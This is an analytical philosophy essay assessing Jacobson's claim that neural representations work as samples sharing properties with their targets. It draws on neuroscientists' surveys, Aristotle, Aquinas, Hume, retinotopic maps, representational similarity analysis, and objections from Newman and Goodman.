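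It doesn't narrow things down to one property. The imprint depends on the ring's shape, but also on how hard someone pressed it and on the tool that engraved it. An orientation-tuned cell's firing depends on the bar, on the contrast between the bar and its background, and on the light that reaches the retina. These are much the same candidates that caused trouble for causal theories of what the frog's state means. Jacobson is in a better position than those theorists in one way. They had to exclude some of the causes of R to allow for error, but Jacobson isn't trying to allow for error at this level, so she can say that the firing samples all of these features at once. But then a scientist who says "this cell represents vertical bars" has chosen to mention only one of the many things that the cell represents. Jacobson's view would then resemble Egan's more than one might have expected.

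The way something uses a sample could also single out a property. Some paint shops have a machine that scans a chip and mixes paint to match. The machine responds to the chip's colour but not its weight, so in the shop the chip works as a sample of colour without any symbol system. Similarly, a later stage of visual processing might respond to which cells are firing but not to how much energy they use.

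This is a good sense of "sample". But once something uses the chip this way, we can naturally ask whether the chip matches the wall it came from. If the new paint comes out too pale because the chip had faded, it is tempting to say that the chip misrepresented the wall. So appealing to use picks out the property, but it also makes it natural to apply the accuracy conditions that Jacobson wants to avoid.

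Jacobson could also reply by appealing to society. In *Representations in the History of Philosophy, and a bit about red pandas*, she observes that someone may learn what pearls are from fake pearls, and that cubic zirconia can fool people who know what a diamond is. If the two stones look the same, early visual responses to them are presumably the same too, yet the concept of a diamond applies to only one of them. She concludes that similarity to a typical instance can't explain what it is to have a concept, and says she would prefer a social account. *Human Errors and My Errata* adds that societies teach people to distinguish correct from incorrect use of their cognitive tools, partly by correcting what they say.

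This is a little like locating Goodman's symbol system in the community rather than in the head. It could help to explain how a person thinks about pearls, or about this slice of cake. It couldn't explain how a cell in a monkey's visual cortex samples orientation and not contrast, since no community corrects the cell. Jacobson may have to say that, for single cells, there is no single right answer about which property is sampled.

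### What neuroscientists write

Jacobson's own evidence about usage comes mainly from reading. In 1999 she searched science journals for "representation" and was surprised to recognise a notion she had studied in Aquinas at college. For her 2013 book she used Web of Science, a database of academic papers, to collect neuroscientific examples. She then tried to restate them in terms of aboutness and content and reports that "it just did not work".

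One of her examples is research on "knowledge representation". The researchers want to know how knowledge is present in the head, and are not looking for states that are *about* knowledge. She makes a similar point about sentences.

This is a sensible way to begin, but the outcome depends on Jacobson's judgment of which restatements sound right. She describes the search in the comments under *Anxiety about the internal*, but doesn't say how many papers she examined or how many could not be restated. Her clearest examples are also unusual, because knowledge, goals and pains are things that a mind can literally have, so "the representation of knowledge" can easily mean "knowledge, as it occurs in the head". Faces and metal bars are not like this, and a neuroscientist may use "representation" differently for faces than for knowledge. Besides, to know something is to know that something is the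 case, so it is hard to see how a brain state that realises a piece of knowledge could lack content.

For objects outside the head, Jacobson quotes a 2008 paper by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini. They reject the idea that a representation replicates its object, since a chair doesn't fit into a skull, but say neuroscientists generally accept two weaker ideas. One is that the representation is similar to the object in some way. The other is only that it has properties, such as firing rates, that are related to the object's properties, such as the orientation of a line. Only the first is good evidence for Jacobson's view, because a representation can have properties related to the object's without sharing them. For example, the height of the column in a thermometer is related to the temperature of the air, but a height isn't an instance of a temperature.

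Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, quote other uses of "representation". A neuroscience textbook mentions a "complete representation of visual space" in columns of cells that one eye dominates. This sounds as if the layout of the cells reproduces the layout of the visual field, which would fit Jacobson's view. But a paper on dogs says that hearing an object's name "evokes a mental representation of the object". The object may be in another room at the time, so this representation is more naturally understood as a state about the object.

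The word "representation" may have other senses too. In slides about representation in the brain, Yohan John suggests that critics of the concept rely too much on recent debates in psychology and philosophy, and neglect how neuroscientists use the word and its older, looser uses in medicine. Jacobson says only that *much* of cognitive neuroscience uses the Aristotelian sense, so she can allow exceptions. But without counts of how often each sense is used, it is hard to say what would show she is wrong.

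### What researchers say when asked

Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, surveyed neuroscientists in two fields. Researchers in the first study place cells and related cells in moving animals. Those in the second use multivariate pattern analysis, which trains statistical classifiers to tell what a person was seeing or doing from a pattern of activity in a brain scan. Vilarroya emailed 266 researchers who had published papers from 2010 to 2015 and asked for their "intuitive definition" of representation, whether and how anyone could measure it, and whether the right unit of analysis was a cell, a local population or a network. He received 102 sets of answers.

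All but one of these authors agreed that a representation involves something neural and something environmental. They described the relation between the two in four main ways:

- The neural activity points to or designates the feature.
- It carries information about the feature.
- It encodes the feature.
- It maps, models, mirrors, pictures or copies the feature.

The last group is the closest to Jacobson, and shows that some working neuroscientists describe representation in terms of likeness when asked what it is. But Vilarroya doesn't say how many authors belonged to each group when he describes them, and he warns against treating such words as reliable signs of a theory. Within the group, "copy" suits Jacobson well, but "map" and "model" suit someone who thinks that representations can be inaccurate.

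Vilarroya thinks that most of the authors could accept a minimal definition, on which a neural representation is a pattern of activity that "stands for some environmental feature" in the workings of the brain. This potential agreement is less informative than it looks, because he had selected papers that used "representation" in roughly the sense of "standing for" something. The definition also doesn't distinguish representing by being an instance from other ways of representing, since a paint chip and a word can both stand for the colour of a wall.

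Favela and Machery gave researchers descriptions of experiments and asked whether they would apply the word "representation", rather than asking for a definition. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised the survey online. 736 people completed it. After exclusions, the main analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers.

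Each participant read four descriptions of studies in which scientists recorded the brain's response to pictures, usually of faces. They then rated six ways of describing the response on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"): as *representing* the stimulus, *carrying information* about it, being *about* it, *responding* to it, *processing* it or *identifying* it. For three of the studies, Favela and Machery randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of the description.

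| Study | What participants read | Result for "representing" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scale | The response came from a single neuron, or from a whole face-responsive area | No detectable difference between the versions |
| 2. Specificity | The area responded only to faces, or to both faces and houses | Psychologists agreed more in the faces-only version; for neuroscientists the difference was not significant |
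| 3. Function | The response merely correlated with faces, or the area also contributed to a larger network | No detectable difference between the versions |
| 4. Error | An area that responds to faces responded once to a house (one version only) | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject calling this a misrepresentation |

In the first study, neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain's response represented the stimulus. Their answers clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting into two opposed camps. They were more comfortable saying that the brain was responding to the stimulus, processing it or carrying information about it. Yet a very large majority in each discipline answered yes when asked separately whether cognition involves representations.

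The six options don't include the brain state *having*, *copying* or *being an instance of* anything, so a neuroscientist who held Jacobson's view could not have expressed it. Most of these results are therefore not evidence for or against exhibiting. Scale had no effect, for instance, but one would expect that whether representations were samples or symbols that could occur at any scale.

Two results are more relevant. One is participants' reluctance to speak of misrepresentation, which Favela and Machery had not predicted. Jacobson would expect this, since neuroscientists who think of representations as samples should find it odd to call one mistaken. But they should also find it odd if they think of representations as natural signs, like smoke, which carries information about fire and can't be false. Or some participants may have thought that a single response to a house was noise.

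In the first study, neuroscientists rated "representing" and "being about" so similarly that Favela and Machery found no significant difference between them. This counts slightly against Jacobson, since the ratings might be expected to differ if "represent" usually has a sense that excludes aboutness. But the evidence is weak, because the same neuroscientists also gave similar ratings to "being about" and "processing", which clearly differ in meaning. Two phrases can get the same score because people are equally unsure about both. When Favela and Machery pooled the three disciplines in the third study, the ratings for "representing" and "being about" did differ significantly.

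### Whether the usage is confused

Favela and Machery conclude that researchers' concept of representation may be imprecise. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), which brings them together with three of their critics, Machery distinguishes two charges. He calls the concept *unclear* because people who apply it commit themselves to little about what follows, such as where in the brain to look or what the state must do. He calls it *confused* because people use one word both for natural signs, which can't misrepresent, and for things like maps, which can.

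This evidence may not show that neuroscientists are unclear about what representation is. A doctor who neither agrees nor disagrees that a coughing patient has pneumonia may know exactly what pneumonia is but want an X-ray. Neuroscientists might likewise have a definite idea of representation but think that a few recordings from one brain area don't settle whether it applies. According to Middlebrooks's summary, Rosa Cao, a philosopher and former neuroscientist who took part in the discussion, makes the related objection that researchers can use the word confidently in various ways that the survey didn't capture. The third study partly addresses the worry about evidence, since participants who learned that the area contributed to a larger network were no more willing to say that it represented faces. But they may have wanted a different kind of evidence.

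The charge of confusion is more threatening to Jacobson, because her argument needs neuroscientists to have a second sense of "representation" and not just be confused about the word. The neuroscientist John Krakauer gives some support to her claim that the word is ambiguous. In the same discussion, he says that it acquired a second use in neuroscience, separate from its use for mental representation, and that he would be willing to give the two uses different names. But he thinks the second use is for information in neurons that correlates with external stimuli. A state can carry information about a face without being anything like an instance of one, so on his account Jacobson would be wrong about what the second sense is.

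The survey results fit Krakauer's account somewhat better than hers, because neuroscientists and psychologists readily agreed that the brain's response carried information. But they might have agreed just as readily to a description in terms of shared patterns if Favela and Machery had offered one.

In an exchange with Jacobson under *Representations in the History of Philosophy, and a bit about red pandas*, her reader Dan suggests that when vision scientists talk about resemblance, they usually mean a model that is about its target partly *by* sharing its structure. When they can't mean that, he thinks they are confusing the vehicle with the content. He admits that Jacobson could equally call them confused whenever they seem to be talking about aboutness. She comes close to doing so, saying that neuroscientists talk this way only in "somewhat alarming paraphrases of what philosophers say".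 If each side may dismiss the quotations that don't fit its view, collecting more of them can't settle the dispute.

It would be more useful to find out which inferences neuroscientists draw from their own statements. One could ask a neuroscientist who says that some cells represent a vertical bar whether the cells have anything in common with the bar beyond a reliable connection to it, and whether the cells would have been wrong if the bar had been horizontal. Favela and Machery came close to asking about error in the last of their four studies, but neither they nor Vilarroya asked what cells have in common with what they represent.

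## In what sense a brain state can share a property with its target

An obvious objection to Jacobson is that brain cells have almost nothing in common with what they represent. Seeing a tomato doesn't turn any part of the brain red, and no part of the brain is as big as a chair.

She needs a less obvious property for a brain state and its target to share. Brain states must be able to have it, which rules out redness, and sharing it must involve more than the kind of reliable connection a thermometer has with the temperature.

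### Aristotle's sense organs

Aristotle says that a sense receives the forms of things without their matter, and that the sense organ becomes like its object. Readers disagree about how literally he meant this. Sorabji's *Body and Soul in Aristotle* (1974) describes two extremes. Thomas Slakey thought that Aristotle was trying to explain perception simply as an event in the sense organs, whereas Friedrich Solmsen doubted that Aristotle thought seeing or hearing had any physical side.

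Sorabji takes the likeness literally. On his reading of Aristotle, if someone looks at a red square, a small, red, square patch appears in the jelly inside her eye. Critics objected that people's eyes don't visibly change colour. In *Intentionality and Physiological Processes*, Sorabji replies that the jelly is deep inside the eye, where nobody in Aristotle's time could have checked.

Sorabji's best evidence is a passage about touch. The organ of touch always has some temperature, and it can't acquire a temperature it already has. Aristotle says this is why we don't notice things that are exactly as warm as we are. The explanation works only if the organ has to take on the temperature it perceives. An organ that only encoded temperature wouldn't have this blind spot, just as a screen at 33 degrees can still display the number 33. If Sorabji is right about the passage, Aristotle distinguished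 having a quality from encoding it, and used the distinction to explain an observation.

Myles Burnyeat, in *De Anima II 5*, denies that in Aristotle's theory the organ physically becomes like its object, in the way that air becomes hot near a fire. Aristotle compares perceiving to using knowledge that one already has, which he says is either not alteration or a different kind of alteration. For Burnyeat, the eye becomes "like" a red thing only in the sense that red appears to the perceiver. He adds that nobody today could believe this theory, since it makes awareness a basic power of animal bodies with no physical process underlying it.

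Victor Caston, in *The Spirit and the Letter*, rejects both readings. He argues that even if perceiving isn't an ordinary alteration, an ordinary alteration could still accompany it. He thinks the organ changes physically but shares only a proportion with its object. Aristotle held that a thing's colour depends on the proportion of white to black at its surface. If a certain purple is three parts white to two parts black, an organ that became three parts hot to two parts cold would have the same proportion without being purple. Jacobson also finds a hint of this idea in Aristotle, and suggests that it may explain how something in the head can be a sample of a colour without having that colour.

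Caston's proposal is the most useful of the three for thinking about brains, because it leaves out the quality and keeps only the ratio. Firing rates can't be purple, but they can stand in a ratio of three to two, so a brain could share that ratio with a purple cloth. The problem is that a great many other things also share it with the cloth, including water and wine mixed three to two in a glass.

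Aristotle may not have meant that the sense organ copies anything. Robert Roreitner (2025) regards the choice between a purely "spiritual" change and a material one as a false dilemma. In *Perceptual Objects as Unmoved Causes*, a later chapter of the same book, he notes that feeling an ice cube doesn't bring a person's flesh to –10°C. On his view, the flesh conducts the cold without reaching that temperature, and the organ discriminates the cold rather than replicating it. If he is right, Aristotle is a weaker precedent for Jacobson than the image of the wax and the signet ring suggests.

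### Colour with nothing coloured

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas distinguished two ways of receiving a form. A kettle on a fire receives the form of heat *naturally* and gets hot, whereas an eye receives the form of a colour *spiritually* or *intentionally* and doesn't become coloured. Brower and Brower-Toland (2008), in *Aquinas on Mental Representation*, explain that he needs the distinction because a person can get hot without being aware of heat, and can think about heat without getting hot.

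The distinction also helps with an older puzzle. To tell white from black, we have to be aware of both at once, but nothing can be both white and black in the same place. Caston recounts a similar example from the ancient commentator Alexander of Aphrodisias. If one person looks at something white while another looks at something black, and their lines of sight cross, the air at the crossing point doesn't turn either colour. There is no contradiction if the forms can be present without colouring anything.

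But it is hard to say what it means to have the form of red without being red. It can't just mean being aware of red, because Aquinas thought that the air between a viewer and a tomato also receives the form in this way, and air isn't aware of anything.

Aquinas often says that a representation is a likeness of its object, and scholars disagree about whether he is explaining aboutness or presupposing it. On the standard interpretations, he explains it in two parts, and likeness, understood as sameness of form, is the second. The special way in which the mind has a form makes the resulting state about something, and sharing the form of stones, for example, makes it about stones rather than cows.

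Brower and Brower-Toland, who focus on concepts rather than sensations, deny that Aquinas thinks the very same form is in the mind and in the things it represents. If the same form were in the mind and in every stone, the stones would have something in common outside the mind, which Aquinas denies. They also reject interpretations on which the two forms are only the same in kind, or only similar. In their view, Aquinas treats "intentional likeness" as a basic feature of concepts and doesn't analyse it further, so to call a concept a likeness of stones is already to say that it is about stones.

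Neither interpretation suits Jacobson, who wants a kind of representation without aboutness. She could reply that modern scholars read aboutness into Aquinas. In *Representations in the History of Philosophy, and a bit about red pandas*, she argues that Robert Pasnau does something like this. Aquinas infers that because the senses are material, they can't represent universals. Pasnau thinks this confuses the features of a thought with the features of what it is about. Jacobson answers that if representing a triangle means having its shape, the inference is good, because any material thing that is triangular is a particular triangle. Her reading makes Aquinas a better reasoner here, which counts in its favour, but it doesn't explain how an eye can have a colour without being coloured. Jacobson says that the eye realises the colour in a way specific to perception, and concedes that one might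 find this circular.

### Copies that can't be false

David Hume thought that ideas are copies of impressions, the perceptions we have when we see or feel something, and differ from them only in being less forceful and vivid. On Jacobson's reading, he thought that an idea of a triangle is literally triangular, so he did not need a special way of having forms. This reading would explain why he denied that anyone can have an idea of a triangle in general, since the angles of such an idea would have to be neither all equal nor unequal.

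We can easily see how an idea could copy an impression, since both are perceptions and both can be red in whatever sense perceptions are red. A pattern of firing and a tomato are much less alike, so Hume doesn't answer the original objection for Jacobson. He does give her a way of thinking about error, because he says that changing anything about an idea except its force and vividness makes it represent a different object or impression.

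Suppose that someone sees a crimson scarf, and that over the years the colour in her memory image drifts to orange. By Hume's rule, the image is now a good representation of orange rather than a bad copy of the crimson. But if the image's origin determines what it represents, then it represents the crimson scarf badly. Hume avoids this result by letting resemblance override origin. Jacobson would find that harder to do, because the causes of a neural response are her best means of determining which of its many properties it samples.

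John Locke argues that an idea can't be false just because it fails to match anything. An idea that contains only what is really in things represents them exactly, and one that contains something else isn't a false representation of those things, because it doesn't represent them. Jacobson cites this passage to support her view that basic sensory states aren't true or false. But Locke says only that an idea can't be false "for this alone", which leaves open that applying an idea to a particular thing could result in something false.

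*Hume* (Jacobson 2013) treats descriptions, but not examples, as a model for representations with aboutness. But examples can also misinform, as when a client asks what colour the hall is and the decorator answers by holding up the wrong paint chip.

Matthen's account in *Image Content* fits this case. He starts from Epicurus, who held that sense impressions are portrait-like traces of things and that error always lies in the opinions we add. Matthen agrees that it would be strange to call a mere trace true, and compares such a trace to a slide projector's image on a screen. But he thinks an image shows a *type* of situation and becomes true or false when asserted of a particular one. For example, a website that presents a photograph of a snowy street as a live view in July is wrong, even though the photograph itself isn't false.

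According to Matthen, perceptual experience applies its image to the here and now simply by being the kind of experience it is. Imagination doesn't do this. If someone imagines a unicorn and there happens to be one exactly like it, that doesn't make her image true. This seems a better account of seeing than Epicurus's, since things look red *over there*, not just red. But it is an account of whole experiences, and a cell in the visual cortex might contribute to a false experience without itself being false.

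### A map at the back of the brain

Spatial order is the best modern candidate for a property that the brain literally shares with what it represents. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is a sheet of tissue at the back of the brain, and neighbouring patches of it generally respond to neighbouring patches of the retina. Neuroscientists call this arrangement a *retinotopic map*. In the passage that Jacobson quotes in *Anxiety about the internal*, Kriegeskorte and his colleagues say that such a map is topologically similar to the image, though it may be smaller and distorted and may emit no light.

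If three spots of light, A, B and C, appear in a row to the right of where someone is looking, they excite three patches of V1, and the patch for B lies between the patches for A and C. "Between" means the same thing for the patches as for the spots, and the patches have this order whether or not anyone interprets them. This is much like Sorabji's reading of Aristotle, except that the shared property is spatial order instead of colour.

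The map doesn't preserve everything about the spots. V1 devotes more tissue to the centre of the gaze than to the edges, so the gaps between the patches for evenly spaced spots might be eight and five millimetres. The map doesn't always preserve neighbourhood either. Two spots that nearly touch across the vertical midline of the visual field can excite patches on opposite sides of the brain, because each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half of the field.

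The map also shares its order with the image on the retina rather than with the scene. The back of a nearby chair and a tree fifty metres away can be next to each other in the image, and therefore in V1. If V1 represents things by sharing their spatial order, it represents a flat pattern of light better than it represents chairs and trees.

A more serious problem is that the layout may not matter to what the brain does. Suppose a surgeon could rearrange the cells of V1 without changing their connections or the timing of their signals. The patches for A, B and C would no longer lie in a row, but each cell would send and receive the same signals, so the person would presumably see and act as she did before. An orderly layout still has practical benefits, such as shorter connections between cells that often exchange signals, and these help to explain why brains have maps. But they don't show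 that any part of the brain uses the layout as a sample of the image's order.

One could answer that the important pattern is in the connections. Perhaps cells that respond to neighbouring points are more strongly connected to one another, which would still be true after the surgery. But then "neighbouring" would mean close together on the retina and strongly connected in the cortex, so the two would no longer share a property in the straightforward way that two rows of spots do. We would need a rule for matching one relation with the other.

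### Deriving the stimulus from the response

Jacobson's own proposal relies on rules of this kind and doesn't require the brain to contain a map. Jacobson calls the two-way derivation between descriptions of the world and of the brain "mathematico-empirical inter-derivability". If *s* describes the stimulus and *r* the response, there must be rules *f* and *g* such that

*r* = *f*(*s*) and *s* = *g*(*r*)

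Dan, the reader who defended accuracy conditions, objected that this gives us only information. Degrees of brightness and degrees of firing could be paired in any way at all, as long as each brightness had its own rate. Here are three possible codes, in spikes per second:

| Brightness | Direct code | Reversed code | Scrambled code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Medium | 20 | 20 | 30 |
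| High | 30 | 10 | 10 |

Someone who knows which code a cell uses can derive the firing rate from the brightness, and the brightness from the firing rate, equally well with all three codes. In the direct code, the rate rises with the brightness. In the reversed code, the rate for medium brightness is still between the rates for low and high brightness. The scrambled code doesn't preserve even that order, so it is hard to see what pattern the firing shares with the light.

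A machine could scan a wall and print the name of its colour from a detailed chart. With the chart, one can derive the name from the colour and, approximately, the colour from the name. The printed card therefore meets Jacobson's condition about as well as a paint chip does. But the card is meant to be a label and the chip a sample, so the condition can't be what distinguishes samples from labels.

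Jacobson replied that neuroscientists want the initial response to reflect all the traits that affect how we react to an object. They also want to be able to infer the processing from the stimulus and the stimulus from the processing. She thought this required something that deserved to be called isomorphism. But the scrambled code also allows inference in both directions. It doesn't help that the response has a value for every feature the system registers, since the system could scramble all of them.

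Real brains may not meet the condition. Jacobson acknowledges that some traits of the stimulus are lost in processing. Different stimuli can then produce the same response. Dan also asked about illusions, such as a stick that looks bent. Suppose that a straight stick in water and a bent stick in air produce the same response. We could then work back from the response to the pattern of light that reached the eye but not to the shape of the stick, so the brain would be sampling the light and not the stick. Jacobson replied that inter-derivability needed some qualification, "and I'm not sure how to".

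In her most promising remark, she doubted that relations other than isomorphism would work as well, because neuroscientists need to generalise across very different kinds of data, from single-cell recordings to brain scans. This need gives them a reason to care which code a cell uses. A researcher who has measured a cell's response to low and high brightness can reasonably guess its response to medium brightness if the cell uses the direct code, but has to measure every level separately if it uses the scrambled one. An orderly code is also safer for the animal, because a slight disturbance in the firing leads to only a slight error about the light.

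Jacobson could therefore require that similar stimuli produce similar responses, as well as that stimulus and response be derivable from each other. This would exclude the scrambled code. It would also exclude the printed card, since the words "grey" and "green" look more alike than the colours do. The required similarity would be a real likeness between brain and world, and experimenters could test for it. But she hasn't shown that neuroscientists require it whenever they call something a representation. If they require only two-way inference, Krakauer's suggestion that they mean information fits their usage better than hers does.

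The stronger requirement would still admit the reversed code, and probably should, since some cells in the retina fire more when the light dims. So the likeness holds only if something beyond the firing rates determines whether more firing corresponds to more light or less.

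## Isomorphism and why it is easy to find

When Jacobson says that a stimulus and the brain's response to it share something that deserves to be called isomorphism, she is borrowing a word from mathematics. Take a set *A* whose members stand in a relation *R*, and a set *B* whose members stand in a relation *S*. An *isomorphism* is a function *f* that pairs each member of *A* with exactly one member of *B*, with nothing left over on either side, such that for all *x* and *y* in *A*

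*R*(*x*, *y*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*))

The direct code from the last section, which assigns 10, 20 and 30 spikes per second to low, medium and high brightness, is an isomorphism if *R* is "brighter than" and *S* is "faster than". The reversed code is also an isomorphism if *S* is "slower than". The scrambled code (20, 30, 10) is not, for either choice of *S*.

A *homomorphism* requires less. If *R*(*x*, *y*), then *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)), but the reverse need not hold, and *f* may send several members of *A* to the same member of *B*. Suppose a cell fires at its top rate for the two brightest levels of light. It can still preserve order, firing at least as fast for one light as for another whenever the first is at least as bright. Someone reading its firing rate could not then tell the two brightest levels apart, but would never get the order of two lights backwards.

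A cell that fires at 20 regardless of the light also passes this test, because 20 is at least as fast as 20. Poth (2023), in *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity*, reports the worry that homomorphisms are so easy to find that anything would represent anything. She also points out that cognitive scientists mostly use "isomorphism" and "homomorphism" as analogies, without checking whether the algebraic conditions hold.

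### Similarities between similarities

Brightness and firing rate each come in an obvious order, but there is no obvious order for a face, a hammer and an eggplant. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman suggested in 1970 looking for a match between relations. The state someone is in when she sees a square need not be square, but it has to be more like her state for a rectangle than her state for a circle, just as a square is more like a rectangle than a circle. In a *second-order isomorphism*, the similarities among internal states match the similarities among the things they respond to.

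An experiment on colour shows how this differs from carrying information. As Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, describes it, the researchers used eight colours of equal brightness and saturation, evenly spaced around the colour wheel. In V4, a visual area beyond V1, the patterns of activity for the eight colours also formed a rough circle, with red close to orange and far from green. In V1 a simple classifier could tell the colours apart, but their patterns weren't arranged in the way that people experience the colours. So V1 carries the information in something more like a scrambled code, while V4 keeps the order. (The circle appears only after the researchers compress the recordings into a few dimensions, and Kob warns that the brain may not work with those dimensions.)

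Jacobson's two-way derivation failed to capture this difference, so second-order isomorphism is a better candidate for what she wants. She appeals to it in *Anxiety about the internal*, though she says it gives a state no semantic content.

### How the comparison works

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, turned the idea into a method. Their problem was a practical one. To compare two brains directly, or a brain with a computer model, researchers would have to decide which neuron in one corresponds to which unit in the other, and usually there is no good way to decide. Comparing similarities avoids the problem:

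1. Show an animal a set of stimuli and record how strongly each neuron responds to each one. This gives every stimulus a list of numbers, its response pattern.
2. For every pair of stimuli, calculate how different the two patterns are. With *n* stimuli there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The results fill a table called a *representational dissimilarity matrix*.
3. Make a table for the same stimuli from something else, such as another brain, a model, or people's judgments of how similar the stimuli are.
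4. Correlate the two tables, pair by pair.

Suppose four lights are at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 along a line, and two neurons respond to them with the patterns (10, 0), (8, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 6). The distance between the first two patterns is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. We can swap the patterns for the first two lights, or reverse the whole assignment so that the light at 0 gets (4, 6) and the light at 3 gets (10, 0).

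| Pair of lights | Distance between lights | Distance between patterns | After the swap | After the reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 0 and 3 | 3 | 8.5 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Correlation with the lights | | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The swap lowers the score substantially, but the reversal doesn't change it, so the geometry doesn't determine which state goes with which stimulus. An animal that turns left whenever the first neuron fires fast will do well with the original assignment but go to the wrong end of the line with the reversed one, even though both assignments get a perfect score.

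The reversal works only because the lights are evenly spaced. If the last light were at 4 instead of 3, with its pattern moved to match, reversing the assignment would lower the correlation to about 0.71. But irregular spacing doesn't rule out every error of this kind. If a thermometer reads five degrees too high at every temperature, the differences between its readings are correct even though every reading is wrong. A second-order match can therefore provide accuracy conditions only if something else determines which state represents which stimulus.

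The experimenter knows which light caused which pattern, but that isn't enough to make any pattern a mistake. In the reversed case, the light at 0 causes (4, 6), so judged by causes alone, the reversed mapping is just a different code. It is a mistake only because of how the animal uses it.

### Monkeys and people

Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, used the method to test whether humans and monkeys distinguish objects in similar ways. They compared responses in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing that deals with objects. Both species saw the same 92 pictures of isolated objects, including faces, bodies, and natural and artificial things.

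| | Monkeys | Humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subjects | 2 | 4 |
| Presentation | 105 milliseconds per picture, with no gap | 300 milliseconds per picture, with gaps of 3.7 seconds |
| Task | Keep looking at one point | Watch a central cross for changes of colour |
| Data | Firing rates of 674 single cells | Brain-scan signals from 316 blocks of tissue, each about 2 millimetres across |

Kriegeskorte and his colleagues measured the dissimilarity of two patterns as 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the patterns across all the cells or blocks. Across the 4,186 possible pairs of the 92 pictures, the monkey and human dissimilarities correlated at 0.49. The researchers then shuffled the picture labels 10,000 times, recalculating the correlation each time, and estimated the probability of getting such a high correlation by chance at below 0.0001.

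In both species, the biggest division was between animate and inanimate objects, and faces and bodies formed separate clusters among the animate ones. The match went beyond these categories, with correlations of 0.51 for pairs of animate objects, 0.20 for pairs of inanimate ones, and 0.19 for pairs with one of each. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found no significant match within the human faces (−0.05) or within the animal faces (0.12), but each set had only 12 pictures, so a weak match would have been hard to detect.

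The human scans also covered early visual cortex, where the division between animate and inanimate was much weaker. In IT, pairs that crossed the division were on average 36 percentile points more dissimilar than pairs on the same side of it. In early visual cortex, the difference was at most 7 points. Several models based on simple features, such as colours and silhouettes, also failed to reproduce the categories.

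The correlation of 0.49 is impressive for such different kinds of measurement, but it compares brains with each other, not a brain with the world. The reader Dan made this point to Jacobson when he suggested that isomorphism between stimulus and response plays no part in this research, which only looks at how a system treats a range of stimuli. He was right about this study's main comparison, which didn't require measuring how similar the objects themselves were. The correlation doesn't measure accuracy either, since a monkey's brain isn't a more or less accurate representation of a human brain.

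To match IT with the objects, we would have to choose how to measure the objects' similarity. A woman's face and an animal's face may be close in category even if they differ greatly in outline and colour. IT seems to follow category more than early visual cortex does. The two pictures on which the species agreed least were an eggplant and the back of a human head, also the only two the human subjects called ambiguous. Kriegeskorte and his colleagues think this fits the idea that IT reflects what someone takes a picture to show as well as how it looks. So whether IT is isomorphic to "the objects" depends on which similarities we measure.

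### Any structure you like

The scrambled code failed to be an isomorphism because neither "faster than" nor "slower than" matched "brighter than". But we can invent a relation that does. Let us say that 10 *outranks* both 30 and 20, that 30 outranks 20, and that the relation holds between no other rates. Then one light is brighter than another exactly when its rate outranks the other's, so the scrambled code is an isomorphism after all.

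This always works. Take any things with a relation *R*, and the same number of other things. Pair them off with a function *f* in any way at all, and define a new relation *S* by the rule that

*S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) if and only if *R*(*x*, *y*)

*f* is now an isomorphism by definition. *S* may be only a list of pairs, but mathematicians count any such list as a relation. A fork, a knife and a spoon therefore have the structure of three levels of brightness. If any relation is allowed, to say that some things have a certain structure is to say only that there are enough of them. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world.

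This refutes the proposal that a brain state represents whatever it shares *some* structure with. It is a much weaker objection to representational similarity analysis, because researchers choose the relation before they look at the result. If the relation is distance between patterns, only two of the 24 ways to assign the four patterns to the four lights give a correlation of 1. Kob similarly defends the method on the grounds that it looks for one specified similarity, which the brain might have turned out not to have. V1, for example, did not have it for colour.

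### Resemblance in both directions

Goodman made a different objection to resemblance in *Languages of Art* (1968). Resemblance is reflexive, since everything resembles itself, but hardly anything represents itself. Resemblance is also symmetric, so if a portrait resembles a duke, the duke resembles the portrait just as much, but he doesn't represent it.

Isomorphism is also reflexive and symmetric. Pairing each thing with itself is an isomorphism, and reversing any isomorphism gives another. So isomorphism can't be sufficient for representation, however strictly we limit which relations count. It could still be necessary, or be one part of a longer account.

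Some philosophers hope that homomorphism can explain why representation runs in only one direction, because there may be a homomorphism from the world to the brain but none from the brain to the world. But the direction of a homomorphism depends on which side has more detail, and the more detailed side is not always the one being represented. A careful drawing of a child's crude wooden aeroplane may have more detail than the toy, perhaps because the artist added rivets, and it is still a drawing of the toy.

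Jacobson argues against her opponents, in the comments under *Anxiety about the internal*, that isomorphism is "cheap and plentiful," and she doesn't want to count one blade of grass as accurate about another. This is a good reason to deny that isomorphism is sufficient for accuracy, but Dan never said it was. He also wanted a definite target and rules for which relations in the model correspond to which relations in the target, and he thought biological function could provide both.

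The blades of grass are at least as awkward for Jacobson. If a thing represents whatever it shares a pattern with, then each blade in a lawn represents all the others in her Aristotelian sense. This is hardly more attractive than saying that the blades are accurate about each other. She does better if she requires copying, since the blades didn't get their shapes from each other. Copying also has a direction, from original to copy, which deals with Goodman's complaint. But then whether one thing represents another depends mainly on causal history, and the isomorphism is only the result of the copying.

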